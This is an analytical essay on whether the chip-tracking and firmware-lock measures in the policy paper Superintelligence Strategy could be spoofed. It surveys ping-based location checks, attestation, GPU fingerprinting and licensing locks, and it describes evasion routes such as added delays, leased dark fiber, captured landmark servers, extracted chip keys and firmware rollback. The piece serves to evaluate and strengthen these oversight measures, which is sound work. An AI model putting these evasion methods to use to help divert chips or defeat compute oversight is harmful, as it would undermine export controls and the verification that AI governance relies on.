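# Can chip tracking be spoofed? An objection to the nonproliferation plan in Superintelligence Strategy

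## What Superintelligence Strategy asks AI chips to do

AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousands to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful ones, but some buyers get them through smugglers. One proposed remedy is to build some of the enforcement into the chip, so that it can provide proof of roughly where it is and will stop working if someone moves it without permission or tampers with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a much-debated version of this remedy as part of a plan for governments to treat AI chips much as they treat the raw material for nuclear weapons.

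Superintelligence Strategy is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They posted it on 7 March 2025 and a revised version on 14 April. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it advises governments to pursue deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Deterrence rests on what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Competitiveness includes building chip factories at home and using AI in the armed forces. Nonproliferation means keeping weaponizable AI away from terrorists and others whom the threat of sabotage does not reliably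 restrain.

Chip tracking is one of several nonproliferation measures in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper calls this measure compute security, which means making sure that AI chips stay with legitimate owners and legitimate uses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists two others: guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as closely as classified intelligence, and building safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

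### The comparison with uranium

Superintelligence Strategy models compute security on the control of enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues write that securing uranium in the nuclear age let states enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of the bomb, and they expect securing computing hardware to do the same for AI.

Superintelligence Strategy relies on chips being physical objects. An H100 has to be manufactured, in an industry that depends heavily on Taiwan, and then shipped, and at any given moment it sits in one building. A government can therefore hope to count chips as it counts kilograms of uranium. It could never hope to count copies of model weights, because anyone who steals the file can copy it without limit and send it abroad in an afternoon. The comparison with uranium has limits, because weapons-grade uranium is kept under guard and hardly anyone has an innocent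 reason to buy it, whereas AI chips do ordinary commercial work in private datacenters all over the world.

Superintelligence Strategy also proposes measuring success by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. This is a sensible measure, but it can miss spoofing, which means making a chip appear to be somewhere, or something, that it is not. The count rises if a stolen chip stops reporting its location, but not if the chip keeps reporting its old one, so successful spoofing would make the plan look more effective than it was.

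### Licenses, inspectors and cameras

Half of the proposal extends export control, the system under which a government requires sellers to get a license before sending certain goods abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020), the US agency that runs the system, the need for a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The rules still apply after the first sale, covering re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country.

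A chip's location settles only one of those points. A chip in a permitted country may still need a license because of who owns its datacenter. BIS guidance applies the license requirement to firms headquartered in restricted countries even when they operate elsewhere, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's June 2026 summary, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

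Superintelligence Strategy proposes a record-keeping system built on this legal base. Sellers would need licenses, and records would show who owns each chip, so that a resale leaves a trace. Inspectors would visit datacenters and compare the racks with the records. Tamper-evident cameras, which show signs of any interference, would monitor the datacenters between visits. Owners who write off old or faulty chips would have to prove that they had taken them out of service, since they could otherwise sell working chips and report them as broken. The chip plays no active part in this, so even an old model with no security features could be included. The system would require staff, access to buildings, and penalties large enough to deter resellers from breaking the rules.

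### What the firmware would do

The other half does involve the chip, through its firmware, the lowest layer of software, which starts the hardware and runs it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as programs and data stored in hardware so that they can't be rewritten while running. The manufacturer can usually replace them between runs. Hendrycks has pointed out that some of the chip-level measures need only a firmware update, not an expensive redesign, so in principle they could be added to chips already in use.

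Superintelligence Strategy proposes several features for AI chips. The system could measure how long messages take to travel between a chip and computers at known locations, which would put a limit on how far away the chip is. With geofencing, the chip would use that result to limit or disable itself outside an approved area. Periodic licensing would make the chip's permission to run expire unless an authorized party renewed it. Networking limits would restrict which other chips it can work with, which matters because training a large model takes many chips working together. A tamper response would make the chip react, for instance by shutting down, when someone interferes with its hardware or firmware.

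Renewing a license remotely is only safe if the issuer knows which chip the request comes from and what software that chip is running. Attestation, a chip's signed proof of its identity and state, provides this information. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, describes the general scheme in its specification *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

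For an AI chip, the exchange would work roughly as follows. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its own firmware, combines it with the random number, and signs the result with a secret key stored inside the chip. The verifier uses the matching public key to check that the signature came from that particular chip. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out a recording of an old reply, and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved version of the firmware. If everything matches, the issuer renews the license. The exchange is secure only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could impersonate the chip from another machine.

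Some of these features only report on a chip, while others control it. Timing and attestation, like the inspections and cameras, give officials information but have no effect until an official acts on it. Geofencing, expiring licenses, networking limits and tamper response act on the chip directly. A smuggler has to fake a report every time one is requested, but may need to break a control only once. If a chip stops answering a reporting system, someone has to investigate, whereas a chip with an expiring license turns off when the license runs out. Automatic shutdown also puts honest owners at risk, since they could lose the use of their machines because of a bug, a dropped connection or an attacker who gains control of the shutdown mechanism.

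The same distinction between tracking chips and disabling them has come up in Congress. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act centers on location. It was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act's draft avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

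### Whom the plan is for

Hendrycks and colleagues direct their nonproliferation measures at rogue actors, whom they describe as "terrorist groups and small pariah states." When Hendrycks presented the paper to AI safety researchers, he put security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers, and said that the compute measures aim to keep large amounts of computing power from rogue states and non-state groups. He said that keeping chips from a powerful state was worth considering but was not the paper's focus.

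He also gave a reason to think the narrower aim is politically feasible. Powerful states should want one another to keep track of their chips, just as the United States has an interest in Russia knowing where Russian fissile material is. On this view, a rival government is a partner in chip tracking, or at least has no motive to undermine it.

The paper's smuggling example, a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, fits badly with this. China is one of the superpowers whose behavior MAIM is meant to explain, not a small pariah state. The example may only illustrate how enforcement works, but the campaign for chip tracking also focuses on China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, backs location verification as a remedy for diversion, the unauthorized movement of legally exported chips to other places or users. Its main concern is diversion to the Chinese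 military.

How good the tracking has to be depends on the adversary. Rogue actors already vary widely, from a terrorist group that may have money but is unlikely to have a semiconductor laboratory to a small pariah state with an intelligence service. China has far more chip engineers and equipment. A spoofing method that only a major state could carry out would not undermine the paper's stated aim, but it would defeat the purpose for which Congress is considering location checks. The Singapore example also weakens the argument from shared interest, because Beijing has good reason to help keep chips from terrorists but no reason to cooperate with a system that keeps chips from China. If the same firmware is used for both purposes, China has a motive to look for its weaknesses, and what it finds may not stay secret.

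### What MAIM needs from chip tracking

Compute security also supports deterrence. A threat of sabotage works on parties with something to lose, such as a government with its own datacenters, but does little against a group that nobody can find. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can prevent smuggling to keep decisions about the most dangerous AI with parties that respond to deterrence.

MAIM, however, relies on espionage and sabotage rather than location reports, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the strategy. They write that frontier AI development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have remarkably lax security. They include location verification among the measures that could "eventually supplement" espionage and sabotage.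 Even if every location report became worthless, a rival's spies could still find a giant datacenter, and its hackers or missiles could still reach it.

If chip tracking could be spoofed, a rogue actor could gather chips in numbers too small to draw attention from outside, and deterrence would not restrain it. Nonproliferation would then depend more on information security, since chips are of limited use to someone without a dangerous model to run on them, although openly published weights weaken that defense. States that wanted to move from mutual threats to an agreement with verified limits would also lose one way to check compliance.

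That last loss matters more if rivals know less about each other's AI development than MAIM's defenders suppose. Jason Ross Arnold, one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, warned that states have a poor view of each other's progress and that sudden advances could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is fair as a defense of MAIM, but it doesn't help states see more, and a trustworthy count of chips would be very useful if they can see little.

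### The objection

In a table of AI risks, *Superintelligence Strategy* classes adding geolocation to chip firmware as a "tame" problem, meaning a technical one with well-defined boundaries and criteria for success. It treats the institutional problems of compute security as "wicked", meaning open-ended and likely to create new difficulties. These include enforcing export controls, reporting suspicious shipments to allies, and verifying that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips. Critics who say that smugglers will spoof the location are partly disputing this classification. Measuring a chip's position may be a tame problem when the owner is honest, but it is less obviously tame when the owner wants the measurement to be wrong and controls the building, the power supply and the network cable.

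Superintelligence Strategy says under "Limitations" that its firmware measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security." A critic therefore gains little by showing that a well-equipped laboratory could defeat one chip, given enough time. The objection is serious if evasion is cheap enough to repeat across thousands of chips and hard enough to detect that the records still show every chip in its place. Tracking that failed in this way could do harm, because officials who trusted the records would send inspectors to fewer buildings.

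A smuggler needs only one method to work, so the plan has to withstand three kinds of attack. Smugglers might try to make a chip seem closer to an approved site than it is, or to steal its identity or remove the lock that would disable it. They might also leave the electronics alone and try to keep the check from ever reaching the chips they have moved.

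## The ping test: can a chip fake its distance?

Having AI chips work out their position from satellite signals, as phones do, and report it would be a poor basis for export control. Satellite signals often can't get through datacenter walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes. Ordinary GPS signals also carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites a GPS attack that cost researchers about $200 to develop. It also describes how a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. Locating a chip by its internet address is no safer, because the owner can route the traffic through a computer in another country.

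Some newer satellite signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, carry a digital signature that makes them harder to imitate. A design brief with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven academics, suggests using these signals as a supplement in datacenters near borders. But the owner, whom a location check has to guard against, would have to install the antenna.

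### From a delay to a distance

Ping-based location verification replaces the chip's own report with an outside measurement. It works like attestation, except that the exchange is timed. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

The chip signs its reply because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer quickly in the chip's place. The landmark times the reply with its own clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

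The measured time t covers the trip out and the trip back. If no message can travel faster than v, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v·t / 2

The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables bend, routers queue messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply, so t is longer than the distance alone would require. The owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but can't make it arrive before light could have covered the distance, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one whose reply was delayed.

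For this reason, the test is much better at ruling places out than at finding a chip. One landmark narrows the chip's location to a circle on the map, and several landmarks narrow it to the area where their circles overlap. That is often enough for export control, where the usual question is whether the chip could be in a forbidden country.

Suppose an owner registers a chip in Singapore, close to a landmark, but runs it in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A message would take a little over 17 milliseconds (ms) to travel the 5,200 km there and back at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, so the round trip would take 26 ms even through a perfectly straight cable. If the landmark receives a valid reply after 2 ms, the chip is at most 300 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, though it could still be in Malaysia.

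### Which speed to assume

Longer reply times are harder to interpret because the calculated distance depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. The table gives the greatest possible distance under each of three assumed speeds. The slowest, 133,000 km per second, is two-thirds of the signal speed in fiber, which allows for detours and queues on the public internet.

| Assumed top speed | 2 ms reply | 20 ms reply | 26 ms reply |
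|---|---|---|---|
| 133,000 km/s (slow network) | 133 km | 1,330 km | 1,729 km |
| 200,000 km/s (fiber) | 200 km | 2,000 km | 2,600 km |
| 300,000 km/s (vacuum) | 300 km | 3,000 km | 3,900 km |

A chip in Shenzhen with an ideal private cable to Singapore would reply in 26 ms. A verifier who assumed a slow network would conclude that the chip was within 1,729 km of Singapore and wrongly clear it. A verifier who assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would clear neither this chip nor an honest one that replied in 20 ms.

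Honest chips often reply slowly. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. IAPS also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul. After some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought the vacuum limit might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

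In their case study, a landmark in Osaka measures a one-way delay of 4.665 ms to a datacenter in Tokyo. At fiber speed, this puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. If a Japanese buyer had resold the chip to Shanghai, the delay would be 24.24 ms and the limit 4,848 km, so officials could not rule out China and would have reason to investigate. At vacuum speed, however, the limit for the honest Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is slightly closer to Osaka than that. The strict formula would therefore put an innocent owner under suspicion because the nearest landmark was in Osaka rather than Tokyo.

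A verifier can also estimate the relation between delay and distance from data. The design brief *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a scheme in which landmarks at known places ping one another and the verifier fits a curve that covers about 95 percent of the results. This gives tighter distance estimates than the physical limit does, but the curve is based on the landmarks' own connections, so an owner with a faster connection can make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is.

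The time the chip needs to sign its reply loosens the distance limit further, by 150 km per millisecond at vacuum speed or 100 km at fiber speed. This hardly matters in the Singapore example, because if signing took 5 ms, 12 ms would remain for the network before Shenzhen became possible, which is ample within one city. But the delay matters a great deal near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk could exclude Kaliningrad only if the complete reply came back in under 0.7 ms. Most AI chips also need an ordinary processor in the same server to relay their signed messages, which adds more delay. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time, but then an owner who signed faster could keep the chip farther away without being detected.

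### Delays, fast links and captured landmarks

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) take three objections from Brass and Aarne's work: owners can increase the delay, they can shorten it with unusually fast links, and an attacker can take over the landmarks.

Adding delay is easy, but its effect depends on how the verifier uses the measurements. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Such attacks work on systems that estimate a location from several delays, because delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others shifts the estimate in a chosen direction. They do not work on a system that only rules places out, because extra delay enlarges the circle of possible locations around each landmark, and the forbidden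 country stays inside those circles.

Brass and Aarne therefore recommend a hard time limit. If a chip takes too long to answer, officials treat its location as unproven, and they can do the same if it doesn't answer. The burden of proof is on the owner, so a chip registered in Canada fails the test if its reply is so slow that it could also be in South Africa, whatever caused the delay.

Repeated tests reduce the false alarms that a strict limit of this kind can cause. In the brief's scheme, each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. The scheme then compares results over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. An honest owner with a decent connection will eventually produce a fast reply. If the verifier uses the vacuum limit, repetition won't help a chip in Shenzhen pass, because no message can travel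 faster than light in a vacuum.

Fast links are the more serious objection. Telecom companies have laid a lot of unused optical cable, called dark fiber, and a chip's owner can lease a strand of it for private traffic. Brass and Aarne estimate a cost of $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. They point out that most earlier research on locating computers by delay assumed nobody would do this.

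Dark fiber removes detours and queues, but light travels no faster in it than in any other fiber. A verifier who assumes a signal speed of 200,000 km per second has already allowed for a direct fiber link with no delays. Beating that assumption requires a radio or laser link for most of the route, and converting the signal at each end may use up the time gained. A verifier who assumes 300,000 km per second has allowed for those links too. Fast-link attacks therefore work only against a verifier who chose a lower speed so that fewer honest owners fail the test.

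More landmarks make that choice easier. If a landmark is in the same city as the datacenter, an honest chip with a direct connection and a quick signature can answer within a few milliseconds and pass even if the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. According to IAPS, several dozen landmarks at most would probably be enough worldwide to rule out restricted countries, with a few each for North America or Africa and many more in East Asia and Eastern Europe. AI Frontiers mentions research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500. Even with extra landmarks, the test fails for a datacenter a few dozen kilometers from a restricted border, because the chip has too little time to sign its reply. Such sites would need inspections or some other check.

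An attacker who takes over a landmark can get around the limit on signal speed, because the distance is calculated from the reply time the landmark reports. In a 2021 study that Brass and Aarne cite, Jiang and colleagues shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks. The brief proposes combining the measurements in a way that tolerates a certain share of false ones. Another defense is to keep landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them, but this conflicts to some extent with the call for dense landmarks near risky borders, where attackers could reach the servers more easily. Under a strict exclusion rule, a single compromised landmark could also clear a chip by reporting a false fast reply, so a careful verifier would want two or three independent landmarks to agree, which multiplies the number of servers needed where they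 are hardest to protect.

### One chip or ten thousand

Training a large model takes many chips, so it matters whether these attacks get harder as the number of smuggled chips grows. IAPS argues that they do if the government also keeps a registry of where each chip should be. An attacker would then have to obtain many chips registered near their actual location and keep every reading consistent with the registry. Brass and Aarne think this would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state attackers.

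The argument is right about the registry but weaker about the network, because ten thousand chips in one building can share the cost of one private cable. At the prices Brass and Aarne give for dark fiber, a line from Shenzhen to Singapore would cost between about $160,000 and $2.4 million a month, although undersea capacity is priced differently. AI Frontiers mentions a $300 million smuggling deal for more than 8,000 chips. The cable would be a modest expense for a buyer on that scale.

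Spoofing more chips increases the chance of a mistake. If each of 1,000 chips had an independent 1 percent chance of giving an impossible reading, at least one would almost certainly do so. But chips behind the same cable do not fail independently, and a spoofed link that works for one of them may work for all.

Faking the location of many chips causes the attacker more trouble at the registered address, because the site has to look capable of housing them. Ten thousand chips need a building with several megawatts of power and cooling, while a single chip could plausibly be in any office. The ping test gives inspectors a specific claim to check, and the claim is easier to check when it covers many chips.

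State support would make the test easier to beat. A terrorist group might be able to lease a cable, but it would struggle to build a fast radio route across a sea or break into several landmarks at once. A major power could attempt both, which matters more for keeping chips from China than for keeping them from the rogue actors Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Brass and Aarne concede that a capable and determined adversary could sometimes get past the test, but they compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

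### What engineers have built

Much of the test already exists in separate parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two people who told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own Tensor AI chips across its datacenters and protect them from theft. Alphabet's problem is easier, though, because it has no reason to deceive itself.

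Someone has also demonstrated a ping test on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration succeeded using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. This suggests that a landmark network would not need its own hardware. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary." Neither account names the builder or gives a measured error, so the prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in a ping test, but little evidence of the test's accuracy. The published accuracy figures come from experiments on ordinary internet computers. The design brief *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites errors of around 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450.

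Nvidia announced its own fleet-monitoring software in December 2025. The datacenter operator installs a program that sends information about the chips to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software could also time messages between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, operators had to opt in, and Nvidia insisted that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

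Nvidia made the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in 2026. Its description of the release mentions power use, faults and daily checks that the firmware is genuine, but no timing test. The signed checks work on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Older chips can evidently support a ping test, since the prototype used them, but a secure test depends on a signed proof of identity that Nvidia's product does not provide for these chips.

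Participation stopped being entirely voluntary on 30 November 2026. Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The requirement was meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg saw the wider compliance program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

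### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has been less encouraging in public. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before passing the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the association opposed the act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

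Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account of what Nvidia thinks. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had never put anything in writing, but had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." The magazine published the interview on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to its questions. This is one politician's recollection in support of his own bill, but it is believable because Nvidia had acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop software to report a chip's location, and by the end of November 2026 it was requiring some customers to use such software.

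Foster and the association may also be talking about different things. Newsroom America reports that the act would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as pings, so a company could truthfully say it can comply even if it has no ping test that withstands a hostile owner. "Potentially infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of a basic test with a cooperative owner. "Untested" is fairer, since neither the H100 demonstration nor the spread of Fleet Intelligence shows how often a determined owner would fool the test or how many honest owners would fail it.

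The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that the trade groups' condition is impossible to meet, because they want the technology proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. A useful trial could be much smaller. One team would run landmarks around a few datacenters in Southeast Asia, and a second team, with a realistic budget and a leased cable, would try to make chips located elsewhere appear to be in those datacenters.

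## Stolen keys and altered firmware: can a chip's identity or lock be defeated?

The ping test measures the distance to whatever device signed the reply, which may not be the chip. If an owner could copy a chip's secret key, another machine at the registered address could answer every ping on time while the chip ran in another country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the test will work only if owners cannot read the keys in their own chips. Adding landmarks or assuming a faster signal would not prevent this spoofing, because the test would be accurately measuring the distance to the wrong machine.

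A copied key would also defeat attestation, because anyone who had it could sign the fingerprint of an approved firmware version. The manufacturer could cancel the key if it learned of the theft, but a signature from a copied key looks exactly like one from the original.

### Can an owner extract the key?

Researchers have shown that physical access to commercial secure processors can expose the secrets stored in them. The evidence on current AI chips is less direct. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider key extraction possible, citing an Nvidia white paper as evidence that the company did not design Confidential Computing, the security feature behind the chips' keys, to withstand advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it is unclear whether current chips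 could protect a key from such an attack. Neither paper reports that anyone has extracted the key from an H100 or a later Nvidia chip.

Much of the doubt comes from the record of other processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware security academics also told the researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Apple's record is more encouraging, because the publicly known ways around the iPhone's startup checks now work only on phones that haven't been updated in years.

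Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they say existing ones may prove secure enough. Comparisons with phones and Intel processors can't establish how secure AI chips are, so someone has to attack the AI chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended a public prize for finding their flaws.

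A location check is hard to secure partly because it has to keep a secret from the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders.

The cost of extracting a key matters as much as whether it is possible. If each chip has its own key, copying one key compromises only one chip. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000. If extraction cost $100,000 per chip, a smuggling ring would have little reason to attempt it, though an intelligence service might. At $1,000 per chip, extraction would add only about 3% to the price. The cost per chip would fall sharply if one flaw exposed the keys of a whole product line.

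### A fingerprint instead of a key

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips without a stored key. Every chip leaves the factory with small physical differences from every other chip, and these affect the timing of its internal operations. A program can turn those differences into a fingerprint, so the owner has no stored secret to copy.

Their program records the order in which an Nvidia chip's many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, update a shared counter. In each round, a unit waits for a short, varying delay and then adds one to the counter. The number it reads from the counter shows its place in the order. After many rounds, the program joins these numbers to form the fingerprint.

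A fingerprint that never changed would be no safer than a key, since the owner could record and replay it. Tee and Happel start the program from a number, called a seed, that determines the delays, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, someone would run the program on it with many seeds and register the results. Later, a server would send the chip one of those seeds that had not been used before, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the registered one.

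For their test, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s, close relatives of the H100, through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. To compare two fingerprints, a and b, they added up the differences between corresponding entries:

D(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Eight of each set of ten runs served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two simulated later checks. Each check was matched to the chip with the closest registered fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval down to 98.5 percent. In a separate comparison of 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

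Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of the more than 100,000 that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, the highest the interval allows, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,500. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more fingerprints per chip. They haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Nobody tried to cheat in their test, so they haven't tested whether an owner could simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. To counter that threat, they propose developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one.

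The program's running time is another obstacle, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the ping test depends on differences of a few milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or an owner found a way to finish 1 percent sooner, the timing would change by 29 ms. That is longer than the 26 ms round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen through a straight fiber, so the test could no longer tell the two cities apart. Tee and Happel recognize this problem but give no figure for the variation. Their results are therefore better evidence that a verifier can identify the chip that answered than that it can locate it.

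### Why a lock is harder to guarantee than a report

Fingerprinting could make location reports more trustworthy, but stopping a smuggled chip from working would take a lock. A 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, led by Gabriel Kulp, proposed one that O'Gara and colleagues describe in detail. It combines a license for a certain amount of computing, a meter that counts how much the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The regulator signs each license, which includes a license number and identifies the chip, so that an owner can't forge it, reuse it or transfer it to another chip. Intel already sells access to some chip features under a licensing system.

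Such a lock works only while the chip runs the right firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two features meant to ensure this. Secure boot lets a device run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory, so that the owner can't restore an older version.

Refusing an update weakens a lock more than it weakens a reporting system, because a missing report or an outdated version can prompt an inspection. A smuggler whose chip is in an unknown building has no reason to care what the verifier sees. If the smuggler never installs the update that adds the lock, or manages to restore the earlier firmware, the chip works fully. The smuggler loses at most one chip in a failed attempt and can try again on the next.

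Any plan to add locks to chips already in use therefore needs rollback protection. Scher and Thiergart report that the H100 appears to have it, but they think the current version is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed. They also consider licensing firmware on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors," and suggest supplementing it with tamper-evident measures such as security cameras, which require access to the building.

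Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-funded government trying to evade a treaty, and they base their view of the H100 on an assessment rather than a demonstrated attack. A terrorist group might well be unable to restore old firmware itself, but it could buy unlocked chips from someone who could. The lock therefore has to withstand the most capable black-market seller as well as the eventual user.

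This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that firmware updates can add these features without physical redesign. They do expect protection to improve as owners replace old chips with more secure ones, and they propose adding tamper-evident seals and motion sensors at the end of manufacturing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each new chip, because a firmware lock is faster to introduce but may have a single point of failure.

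Chips already sold would remain a weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will operate for years with limited guarantees or none. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Waiting for ordinary turnover would cost governments far less. If AI chips last about three years, an assumption O'Gara and colleagues consider, most of the unprotected stock would wear out or lose its value within a few years of the first secure generation. But each year that secure chips are delayed adds another year's production to that stock.

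### Matching the protection to the owner

CNAS acknowledges that chip companies do not usually design the commercial versions of these features to resist a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the chip. It proposes matching the protection to the setting. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care whether they are detected.

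CNAS recommends introducing protection in stages. Early licensing firmware could serve as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Manufacturers would then make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would be closer to tamper-proof and need fewer inspections. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

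Tamper evidence can deter a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, because an inspector who found a broken seal could put its future supply at risk. It does not deter a buyer whom no inspector will ever visit. A terrorist group doesn't fit neatly into any of the three settings, since it would care as little about discovery as an openly hostile state but would have far less to spend. A lock meant to stop such a group would have to work without inspections, though it would not have to withstand a national laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues call this intermediate protection tamper-resistant, meaning that some attackers can't afford to defeat it but others can.

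Tamper protection is difficult to build around an AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips use hundreds of watts and need powerful cooling. An enclosure that erases a chip's keys when it detects tampering might also erase them by mistake, and even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that there are no applicable standards for tamper protection on AI chips, so governments also lack a ready-made requirement to write into export rules.

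### Checks that do not depend on the chip

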